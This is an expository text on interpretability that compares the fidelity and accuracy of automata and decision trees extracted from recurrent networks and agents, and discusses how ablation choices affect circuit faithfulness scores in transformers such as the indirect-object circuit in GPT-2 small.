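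With 1,000 training strings, the two accuracies determine the fidelity almost exactly, at 95.4%. With 300, it could be anywhere between about 62% and 87%, and with 50 the accuracies barely constrain it. Zhou suspected that the dilemma depends partly on the amount of training data, and these figures are consistent with that. Networks trained on more data made fewer errors, so there were fewer strings on which an extracted automaton could not both match the network and be correct.

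Even the 95.4% figure makes the automata look better than they are. They made so few errors that they could have reproduced at most one in about 230 of the networks' mistakes. Someone studying the automata would therefore learn almost nothing about when the networks fail.

The larger automata that Omlin and Giles passed over may have been more faithful to the networks. With 1,000 training strings, these automata had an average accuracy of 95.59%, very close to the networks', so their fidelity could have been anywhere from about 91.0% to 99.8%. The published averages aren't enough to determine whether the automata copied the networks' errors or made about as many errors on other strings.

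Similar accuracies are thus weak evidence of fidelity, although researchers still rely on them. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts logical rules from networks, treats the high accuracy of its rules as a sign of high fidelity, because rules that closely mirror a network should be about as accurate as the network. On one task, the networks were over 95% accurate and the best rules 94%. These accuracies guarantee a fidelity of at least 89%, because two classifiers that are nearly always right must mostly agree. But if both had been 75% accurate, their fidelity could have been as low as 50%.

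### TREPAN: copying the network to get better rules

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a *decision tree* from a network. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests that lead to a leaf, which gives the input's class. TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

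TREPAN never aims at the correct labels. It first replaces the label of every training example with the network's own classification. It then grows the tree at the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that node. The product estimates how much disagreement with the network the node is responsible for. To choose a test, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples. Where the training data runs short, it makes up new inputs that satisfy the conditions leading to the node and has the network classify them. A node becomes a leaf once it almost certainly covers a single class, and in the experiments the whole tree could have at most 15 internal nodes.

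TREPAN therefore optimised fidelity under a limit on size, but Craven and Shavlik judged its trees by accuracy as well as fidelity and complexity. They also compared them with trees that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the correct labels. The last column below follows from the equation for fidelity if each task is treated as a yes/no question, and is not among their results.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors that TREPAN copied |
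|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

In all four tasks, trees trained to imitate the network were more accurate than trees trained on the correct labels, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The imitating trees were still less accurate than the networks, so where the two disagreed the network was usually right, and copying it more closely would have raised both fidelity and accuracy. On heart disease, for example, they disagreed on 5.9% of cases, with the network right on 4.3% and the tree on 1.6%.

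The promoter results also show that two models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet it corrected more than half of the network's errors and made new errors on nearly 9% of the test cases.

Fidelity can thus be useful even to someone who only wants accurate rules, because a network can label any number of new inputs while correct labels are scarce. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes using a model's outputs in place of true labels as a general way to build readable substitutes for the model. Zhou's advice to drop fidelity still makes sense for judging the final rules, as long as it isn't taken to rule out training them on the network's labels.

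*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how closely simple surrogates could match the outputs of networks that predict numbers. In several cases, high-fidelity surrogates predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on it. The surrogates had captured most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a simple model.

### Agents that act in an environment

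Bewley argued in 2020 that the dilemma gets worse when the black box is an agent, such as a program that drives a car in a simulator. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which affects the next state. There is usually no list of correct actions, so Bewley replaced accuracy with expected reward over time. An interpretable copy can earn the same reward as the agent while acting quite differently, much as two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

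Researchers can also measure the copy's fidelity to the agent on the states that the agent encounters, on those that the copy encounters when it is in control, or on states of special interest. These measures differ because a small deviation by the copy leads to a slightly different state, where it may deviate further.

The measures diverged widely when Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a study by Coppens and colleagues, trees that imitated an agent playing a Mario game levelled off at about 30% less reward than the agent, and doubling the size of the tree brought no gain.

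He also questioned a study in which Bastani and colleagues trained a tree on states that the tree itself encountered and then used the tree to prove that the original agent was stable. If the agent encounters different states, the proof may not apply to it.

Bewley, like Zhou, concluded that there is no coherent compromise between fidelity and performance. Researchers who want to replace the agent should optimise the copy's reward, and those who will keep using the agent should optimise fidelity on the states that matter to them. For the second group, he thought a copy that generalised better than the agent was "an actively bad result", because it could hide the agent's limitations.

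### Could a corrected automaton still describe the network?

Zhou and Bewley both assume that an explanation that leaves out the network's mistakes is a worse account of the network, but this is disputable. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the actual use of it, which includes slips of the tongue and the effects of limited memory. A grammar that leaves out the slips may still describe what the speaker knows. In the same way, the four-state automaton may describe the rule that a network approximates, while drift in the network's state vector accounts for the errors.

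Omlin and Giles's observations partly support this. Besides the drift, they found that the state vectors of a trained network tend to form clusters, which are usually better separated in networks that generalise well. They hypothesised that these clusters correspond to the states of the automaton the network has learned.

The defence is too easy to make, because any rule fits any network if every disagreement counts as a slip. High accuracy does not prove competence either. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the query method that Dave and colleagues later tested. It examined networks with 100% accuracy on their training and test sets. Some had not learned the intended language, and extraction found strings that they misclassified.

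To support the defence, researchers would have to choose the automaton without using the correct labels, because otherwise its correctness may come from the labels and not from the network. They would also need a cause for the errors that predicts where they occur. Drift would cause errors on long strings, as Omlin and Giles found, but it does not explain the network that wrongly accepts 000 and 1000 yet classifies every longer string up to length 15 correctly. For that network, they would have to find another cause or accept that its rule is not quite "no 000".

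A stronger test of whether drift causes the errors would be to remove the drift. Researchers could leave the weights unchanged and, after each symbol, move the state vector back to the centre of its cluster, using clusters found without labels. If the errors disappeared, drift would be a convincing explanation for them.

The two earlier studies of networks with built-in discrete states came close to this. Zeng and colleagues restricted the state values to fixed steps whenever the network classified a string. Das and Mozer treated each state vector as a noisy version of one of finitely many states, and had the network recover the most probable one. But both groups trained their networks with these mechanisms in place, so the better generalisation they reported does not show that an ordinary network had already learned the right states.

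A successful defence would also make fidelity relevant again, because the automaton and the account of drift would together predict the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Researchers could check those predictions against the network string by string.

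## What agreement between an automaton and a network can and cannot show

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the automaton and the network agree, so it depends on which inputs are tested. The same automaton and network can agree on half of all strings of length 10 and on 99.97% of those of length 100.

### The same automaton on different test strings

Suppose that a network has learned the "no 000" language perfectly, and that someone explains it with a one-state automaton that rejects every string. The two disagree exactly on the strings that avoid 000. Let $a_n$ be the number of these strings with length $n$. From length 3 on, each of them ends in 1, 10 or 100, and whatever precedes that ending is a shorter string without 000. Therefore

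$$a_n = a_{n-1} + a_{n-2} + a_{n-3}, \qquad a_0 = 1,\; a_1 = 2,\; a_2 = 4$$

and the automaton's fidelity on random strings of length $n$ is $1 - a_n/2^n$. A balanced sample, in which the network accepts half the strings and rejects the other half, gives a different picture:

| Length | Random strings that avoid 000 | Fidelity on random strings | Fidelity on a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 50% |
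| 20 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.026% | 99.97% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.000006% | 99.999994% | 50% |

In general, if the network accepts a share $p$ of the test strings, then

$$\text{fidelity} = p\,\phi_{\text{acc}} + (1-p)\,\phi_{\text{rej}}$$

where $\phi_{\text{acc}}$ is the agreement on strings the network accepts and $\phi_{\text{rej}}$ the agreement on those it rejects. For the automaton that rejects everything, these are 0 and 1. Reporting them separately would expose it at any length.

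A balanced sample does not reveal every wrong automaton, though. A five-state automaton that rejects exactly the strings that contain 0000 accepts every string in the language. It also rejects nearly every long random string outside the language, because only 0.07% of random strings of length 200 avoid 0000. Its fidelity to the correct network is 99.93% on random strings of that length and 99.97% on a balanced sample, but zero on strings whose longest run of 0s is exactly three.

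A researcher can look for strings on which a network and an automaton disagree by editing one symbol in strings on which they agree. In a 2018 study of network verification, Wang and colleagues drew strings of length 200 that the network and the correct automaton both classified correctly, then tested the strings made by inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol. They tested five types of network, of which the Elman network was the simplest. On Tomita's third language, for 96% of the strings an Elman network rightly accepted, it rejected at least one edited version that also belonged to the language. The other four types never did this. This result measures accuracy because the automaton was the correct one, but the same procedure with an extracted automaton would measure fidelity near the chosen strings.

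An agreement score is also easier to interpret if we know how well a constant answer would do. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* compares its own method with clustering on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. For Tomita's seventh language, the automata from clustering agreed with the network on 57% of the strings. The smallest of these automata had a single state, so it gave every string the same answer, but a reader who saw only the 57% might take it for partial success.

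### Low fidelity to an accurate network

If a network and an automaton both classify every test string correctly, they agree on all of them, and measuring fidelity adds nothing. To get a less trivial measurement, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings, two from inside the language and two from outside. They trained each type of network once on the altered data for each of three languages, and extracted an automaton with 20 clusters. The networks' accuracy was 0.99 or 1.00 in every case, whether measured with or without the noise. The fidelity of the automata varied much more:

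| Network type | Tomita 3 | Tomita 4 ("no 000") | Tomita 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative integration | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Multiplicative-integration networks approximate second-order networks with less computation by multiplying the input's contribution by the state's contribution unit by unit. On the seventh language, the extracted automaton agreed with its network on 40% of the strings. The better of the two one-state automata, "always accept" and "always reject", would have agreed with the network on at least half.

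The network's accuracy did not reveal this failure, but the automaton's accuracy would have. By the limits derived earlier for yes/no tasks, a network accuracy of 0.99 and a fidelity of 0.40 put the automaton's accuracy between 0.39 and 0.41. Whenever the network is almost perfect, fidelity and the automaton's accuracy are nearly equal. The test therefore separates fidelity from the network's accuracy, but provides little evidence about automata that are faithful but inaccurate.

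Wang and colleagues concluded that high fidelity indicates a network that tolerates noise, and that multiplicative-integration networks are more sensitive to noise. The first conclusion does not follow, because an automaton could also be perfectly faithful to a network that had learned the wrong labels. The second is doubtful, since these networks still scored about 0.99. The extraction may instead explain the lower fidelity of their automata, which rose when Wang and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 6 to 30. This suggests that 20 clusters had merged states that the network kept separate. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since each cell of the table comes from a single trial.

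### Searching for disagreements with $L^*$

An alternative to sampling is to test every string up to some length. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) counts how many of its learned representations agree with the true language on every string of up to six symbols. Agreement on short strings does not establish full equivalence, so the paper checks that separately against the smallest correct automaton.

If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states agree on every string up to length $m + n - 2$, they agree on all strings. For two four-state automata over 0 and 1, this requires testing 127 strings. A network has no such number of states to put into the formula, so no finite list of strings can prove that an automaton matches it.

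Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav searched for disagreements instead, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They built on $L^*$, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a *teacher*. The teacher has to handle two kinds of query:

- A *membership query* is a single string, which the teacher labels "accept" or "reject".
- An *equivalence query* is a whole automaton. The teacher either approves it or returns a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

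Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher when extracting an automaton. Their method uses no correct labels except those of two sample strings, one to accept and one to reject, so the automaton can reproduce the network's errors.

Suppose the network has learned "no 000" correctly. $L^*$ begins by having it classify the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so the first proposal is a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample. $L^*$ cuts endings from it, here 0 and 00, and tries them as continuations after various beginnings:

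| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

$L^*$ treats beginnings with the same row as the same state until some continuation separates them. For example, the beginning 1 has the same row as the empty string. The four different rows are states A, B, C and D of the running example, and $L^*$ has found them without using any state vectors.

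A network's errors make the automaton that matches it larger. The network that Watrous and Kuhn trained wrongly accepts 000 and 1000. If its one undecided answer counts as "accept" and it handles all longer strings correctly, the smallest automaton that always agrees with it has nine states. Five of them exist only to track strings that are, or could still become, 000 or 1000. The two errors therefore more than double the number of states, which helps explain the hundred-state automata that Dave and colleagues obtained from partly trained networks.

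Equivalence queries are the hard part, because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from the network's state vectors, much as Omlin and Giles did, but with few regions at first. They then run the two automata side by side. When these differ, they have the network classify the strings behind the conflict:

- If the network contradicts the automaton from $L^*$, the string is a counterexample, and $L^*$ revises its automaton.
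- If the network contradicts the second automaton, the regions are too coarse, and the algorithm splits one of them.

The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network. However, agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. In one experiment with an LSTM, the search ended too early, with a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

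The search's advantage over random testing was large for balanced parentheses, a language of letters and brackets in which every bracket is matched. A GRU and an LSTM both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. When Weiss and colleagues used random strings to look for counterexamples, the automata extracted from them followed the nesting only to depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM, and agreed with their networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. With the search, both automata reached depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98%. Random strings seldom contain properly nested brackets, so testing with them seldom reveals that an automaton stops at depth 2.

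Weiss and colleagues also tried the fixed grid method of the 1990s, with two intervals per unit, on networks trained on small random languages. After 1,000 seconds, the method had produced unfinished automata, often with more than 60,000 states, that could process almost none of the strings of length 1,000. On the strings they could process, the automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of inputs that the automaton can process.

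### A perfect test score and 25.net

The search can also expose errors in a network that seems to have none. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. It also accepted 2hs.net and 5x.nem.

These errors did not appear on the test set because it came from the same source as the training set. Weiss and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Gorman and Sproat trained a network on 22 million examples of number normalisation (converting between ways of writing numbers). The network made no errors on 2.2 million further examples but made a few on a final set of 240,000.

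A counterexample shows that the network and the proposed automaton disagree on a string, but not which of them is wrong. The search found seven for the email network. The network was wrong on three of them, and the automaton was wrong on the other four. Telling these cases apart required checking the strings against the definition of a valid address.

The extraction failed on this network. After about three minutes, $L^*$ proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the next revision ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The disagreements between the network and the proposed automata gave them useful information about the network, but they did not obtain a faithful explanation of it.

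### Kolen's objection

The grid methods of the 1990s and later clustering methods treat nearby state vectors as the same state. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this can yield finite-state descriptions of networks that have no such structure. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Nearby states don't always meet this condition, because some systems drive them apart.

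One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part. The output is A for numbers below one third, B for the middle third and C above that. Starting values of 0.100 and 0.101 give the same first eight outputs. At the ninth, the numbers are 0.600 and 0.856, so the outputs are B and C. Halving the initial gap delays the first difference in output by only about one step.

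Recurrent networks can also send nearby starting points to very different states. Kolen built a network with three state units and followed a thousand starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seventeen updates, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs. After fifty, they had spread over the whole region that the network's states occupy. However small the boxes used to divide the state space, an extracted state of such a network will eventually have several possible futures. The extracted machine then looks nondeterministic, and Kolen thought that distinguishing a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many was probably intractable.

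His other argument concerns the choice of regions. Suppose a point moves around a circle at a steady speed, and an observer checks it at regular intervals, writing "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The observer writes a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The pairs of runs from points with many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton accepts, because the number of l's depends on the number of r's, which has no limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the language belongs to a still more complex class. The points move as before, so the complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

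This second argument is weaker against extraction from a single network than it first appears. The language comes from a collection of points, and in the two-region case one point with a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run pair. Also, the observer of the circle defines the outputs, whereas a network trained to accept or reject strings has its own output unit. A bad choice of regions will make an automaton give different answers from the network on some strings, which researchers can look for.

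Kolen conceded that none of this may matter to someone who uses the network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. Zhou later called this purpose rule extraction using neural networks. Kolen also questioned why anyone would need a network for it, since algorithms such as Angluin's $L^*$ already existed. But $L^*$ needs a teacher, and a network can serve as one when only labelled examples are available.

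### Do trained networks behave this way?

The query method avoids part of Kolen's first objection. $L^*$ groups beginnings together when the network gives the same answers for every continuation tried so far. Kolen defines a state the same way, but over all continuations. The method uses regions of nearby vectors only to find counterexamples, and it divides a region only after the network's answers show that the region is too coarse. It would still miss a divergence that appears after more symbols than the search has explored.

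Several studies bear on whether trained networks diverge in this way. In their 130 extractions per language, Wang and colleagues also varied the random state vector from which each second-order network started. This vector strongly influenced the automaton's accuracy when there were few clusters, but its effect was negligible when there were enough. This is good evidence that neither the starting vector nor the exact number of clusters determines the result for these networks, though it does not directly test whether two nearby vectors stay close as the network processes more input.

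*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* comes closer to such a test. Its method merges two beginnings into one state only if the network gives the same answer for both and their vectors point in almost the same direction. From 300 strings, the method recovered the correct automaton in every run for Tomita's first six languages and in three of five runs for the seventh. On the sixth language, a network was 100% accurate after both 2 and 20 epochs of training, but the method needed far fewer strings to recover the correct automaton after 20. For the first six languages, the automata before minimisation also tended to shrink during training, so the networks seem to have gradually given equivalent beginnings the same vector.

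The study offers a possible reason. If training keeps enlarging the weights, the state units move towards their extreme values of −1 and 1. A network whose units take only those values has finitely many possible state vectors and is itself a finite automaton. For networks close enough to that limit, the study proves that two vectors must represent the same state if their similarity exceeds a given threshold. Kolen's diverging points cannot arise among vectors that similar. The explanation is speculative, as the study acknowledges, and the evidence comes from small regular languages.

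For nested brackets, Dave and colleagues measured how much the automata's accuracy varied over ten training runs. With second-order networks, the standard deviation was between 0.5 and 3 percentage points for both clustering and the query method. With GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks, it was often 16 to 22 points for the query method and 5 to 15 for the clustering methods. Extraction was therefore much more repeatable with second-order networks. This variation does not measure whether an automaton matches its own network, because a method can produce similar accuracy on every run while misrepresenting the network each time, and differences in accuracy may come from real differences between the trained networks.

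These results suggest that what Kolen described can happen, but mostly doesn't in networks trained successfully on small regular languages. There is less reason to be confident of this for languages that no finite automaton can recognize.

### Extraction from models of text

Small artificial languages remain the standard test. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a fidelity of 100 for all seven Tomita languages and for seven variants whose inputs are decimal numbers. The paper's printed formula for fidelity adds up the differences between the network's answers and the automaton's, so perfect agreement would score 0. The 100s are presumably percentages of agreement.

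Fidelity has been much lower on ordinary text. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, extracted automata from networks that classify texts, such as film reviews, as positive or negative. An earlier clustering method averaged less than 60% fidelity. Their method reached over 90% using *probabilistic automata*, which attach a probability to each transition. The user sets the required fidelity and the method searches for the smallest number of clusters that achieves it, so requiring 99% produces a larger automaton than requiring 90%.

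The higher figure is not quite comparable to the fidelity of an automaton for "no 000", because the probabilistic automaton reads the clusters that the network passes through, followed by the final label, rather than the words of the review. It describes how the network's states follow one another, but it cannot be run on a new review without the network.

Transformers raise a further difficulty because they do not keep one state vector that they update after each symbol. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats the transformer as a black box, approximates its behaviour during text generation with an automaton whose states are continuous, and converts that automaton into an ordinary DFA.

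*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) presents the first formal reduction from the type of transformer used in language models to *weighted automata*, which assign each string a number, such as its probability, instead of accepting or rejecting it. The construction relies on a Hankel matrix, which resembles the table that $L^*$ fills in but has numerical entries, with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. The size of this matrix is a serious obstacle, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 125 trillion beginnings of three tokens. According to the paper, the computation needed to capture a transformer's probabilities over a realistic vocabulary is why nobody has yet verified practical language models with automata. The paper leaves open whether randomised algorithms could avoid building the whole matrix.

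A smaller alphabet would make the task easier, but someone has to choose it. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) applies automata learning to the strategies of AI agents, with a language model guiding the abstraction. Kolen's point about the observer applies more strongly here than to strings of 0s and 1s. If the abstraction treats two different actions as the same symbol, an automaton can agree perfectly with the abstracted record while leaving out an important difference between them.

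### Equal answers from different internal steps

Even if an automaton agreed with a network on every possible string, the network could still work in more than one way. For "no 000", one machine might count the 0s at the end of the string, while another might store the last two symbols. The second machine needs five states because it distinguishes strings that end in 01 from strings that end in 11. No continuation separates these two states, so minimisation merges them and leaves the same four-state automaton as the first machine. Extraction would therefore give identical results for networks that worked in these two ways, although their state vectors would carry different information.

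A transformer could solve the task without any running state by checking every group of three neighbouring positions at once and rejecting the string if any group is 000. The four-state automaton would predict all the transformer's answers correctly, but it would be wrong as an account of the procedure, since nothing in the transformer would move from A to B to C along the string.

Researchers have to look at the internal vectors to examine the procedure. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on languages defined by automata and counted a predicted symbol as correct if the automaton allowed it. The transformers made no errors on two of three languages, and their best accuracy on the third was 98.3% per symbol. At that rate, if the errors were independent, only about half of 40-symbol strings would be free of them.

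To check whether the transformer tracks the automaton's current state internally, the study then trained a simple classifier to read that state from the transformer's hidden vectors. It reports that the classifier's results showed the imperfect learning of the third language more clearly than the accuracy did. Comparing answers could not have supplied this information about the inside of the model. Still, a classifier may be able to read the state even if the transformer never uses it to choose the next symbol. To test whether the transformer uses the state, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answers change too, as in causal scrubbing.

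## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the model

To score a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it by changing the model's internal vectors. They then measure the model's average performance on the task over many inputs and compare it with the intact model's.

In Miller and colleagues' notation, the circuit $C$ of a model $M$ computes

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

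where $a$ stands for the activations outside the circuit and $\tilde{a}$ for their replacements. The "do" means that the researcher sets these values instead of letting the model compute them.

An extracted automaton runs without the network, so it needs no replacement values. A circuit's components still use the model's weights, and they read from a residual stream that also contains the values researchers substitute for the removed components. The same set of heads can therefore get very different scores depending on the values they choose.

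### What fills the gaps

Four kinds of replacement are common enough to have names:

- *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on another input. Often this is a *counterfactual* input, which resembles the test input except in the detail that decides the answer.
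- *Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed, uses the constant that keeps the output closest to the intact model's.

A made-up model for the "no 000" language shows how they differ. It adds the outputs of two components, then accepts if the sum is positive, rejects if it is negative, and is undecided if it is 0. Component B always outputs 1. Component D outputs −2 if the string contains 000, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1 for strings in the language and −1 for all others, so the model is always right. Half of the test strings contain 000.

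| Ablation | Keep D, replace B | Keep B, replace D |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rejects strings with 000, undecided on the rest | Accepts every string |
| Mean | Always right | Undecided on every string |
| Resample | Always right | Right half the time |
| Optimal | Always right | Undecided on every string |

Whether D alone is a good circuit depends on the ablation method. B carries no information about the string, but the model needs its constant output. Zero ablation removes that constant, while the other three methods keep it. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs, so the result also depends on the choice of those inputs.

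Researchers also choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. *Node ablation* replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while *edge ablation* replaces it for only one of them. If a head sends information to two others and only one of these connections belongs to the circuit, edge ablation can remove just the other connection, whereas node ablation has to keep or remove the whole head. An edge-level circuit is therefore a more detailed claim. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the 26-head circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences as 963 edges.

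### The normalised faithfulness score

A raw performance figure for a circuit is hard to interpret without knowing how the model does when nothing is left of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a score that takes this into account:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is any measure of performance, averaged over the test inputs:

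- $m(C)$ is its value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.
- $m(M)$ is its value for the intact model.
- $m(\emptyset)$ is its value for the empty circuit, that is, when they ablate everything.

Marks and colleagues used mean ablation, and they describe the empty circuit's performance as what the model can do with information about the task but not about the particular input. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it matches the intact model's average. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

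The baseline $m(\emptyset)$ depends on the ablation method. Suppose $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and averages 4 for the intact model. If mean ablation removes all information that favours either answer, $m(\emptyset)$ is about 0. For resampling, suppose the wrong answer is the right one for each counterfactual input. Replacing every activation then reproduces the model's output on the counterfactual, so $m(\emptyset)$ is about −4. A circuit that gives both answers equal logits has $m(C) = 0$, so it scores 0 against the mean-ablation baseline and 0.5 against the resampling baseline.

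An average can also hide failures. If we keep D and set B to zero in the made-up model, the sum favours the right answer by 2 on strings with 000 and by 0 on the others. The average is 1, the same as the intact model's, and the empty circuit's average is 0. The circuit therefore gets a perfect score of 1, although it is undecided on every string it should accept.

### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

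The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022 became the usual test case for these methods. It completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called *indirect object identification* because the missing name is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The intact model averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

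"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. It did not set outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output. The reference sentences used the same templates as the original sentences but with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and there was no right answer. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. The paper also took a separate average for each template so that every position kept its grammatical role.

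Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 heads at particular token positions, 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the intact model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This percentage is calculated without subtracting a baseline. It also depends on the MLP layers, which are outside the circuit but which Wang and colleagues left running. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

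A simpler circuit, which left out several of the 26 heads, matched the intact model more closely than the 87% circuit did, coming within 0.1 of its average logit difference. If closeness to that average were the only criterion, the simpler circuit would have been the better explanation. But Wang and colleagues knew it was incomplete. When they ablated the main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. These backup heads normally do something else, so a circuit without them can pass the test.

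They therefore added a test of *completeness*. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and never learn of the other. Removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit then fails and the model does not. If $F$ is the average logit difference and $K$ is any set of components in the circuit, a complete circuit keeps

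$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

small for every choice of $K$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The difference was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads with the same function. It reached 3.09 when they searched for the worst sets, adding one component at a time. That is 87% of the intact model's logit difference, so there are sets whose removal affects the circuit and the model very differently. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not usually interpret them. The simpler circuit failed even on random sets, but under the search for the worst sets the two were about equally bad.

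*Minimality* is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing unnecessary. A head $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ matters once $K$ is gone. This condition lets a backup head count as necessary even though removing it alone changes little. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the intact model's logit difference. That is a low bar, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some heads contribute little.

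"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, John, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The result is good evidence that repetition affects the model's answer, though the paper concedes that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

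Later studies often test completeness more simply, by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a perfect circuit as one with a faithfulness of 1 whose removal leaves a score of 0. This tests the 2022 condition only when $K$ is the whole circuit. The test would detect a second identical circuit, but it could miss the mixed sets on which the indirect-object circuit failed.

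### How far the score moves

In 2024 Miller and colleagues asked how much of a faithfulness score comes from the circuit and how much from the way researchers test it. They listed six choices that an ablation experiment involves:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
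| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit does not specify |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered input |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. It then varied some of these choices on three published circuits.

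The original method found that the indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but recalculating the figure with other ablation methods gave different results. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, although the drop was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Some combinations gave results above 100%, and others gave results below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Edge ablation at specific positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the model, and its median was well over 100%.

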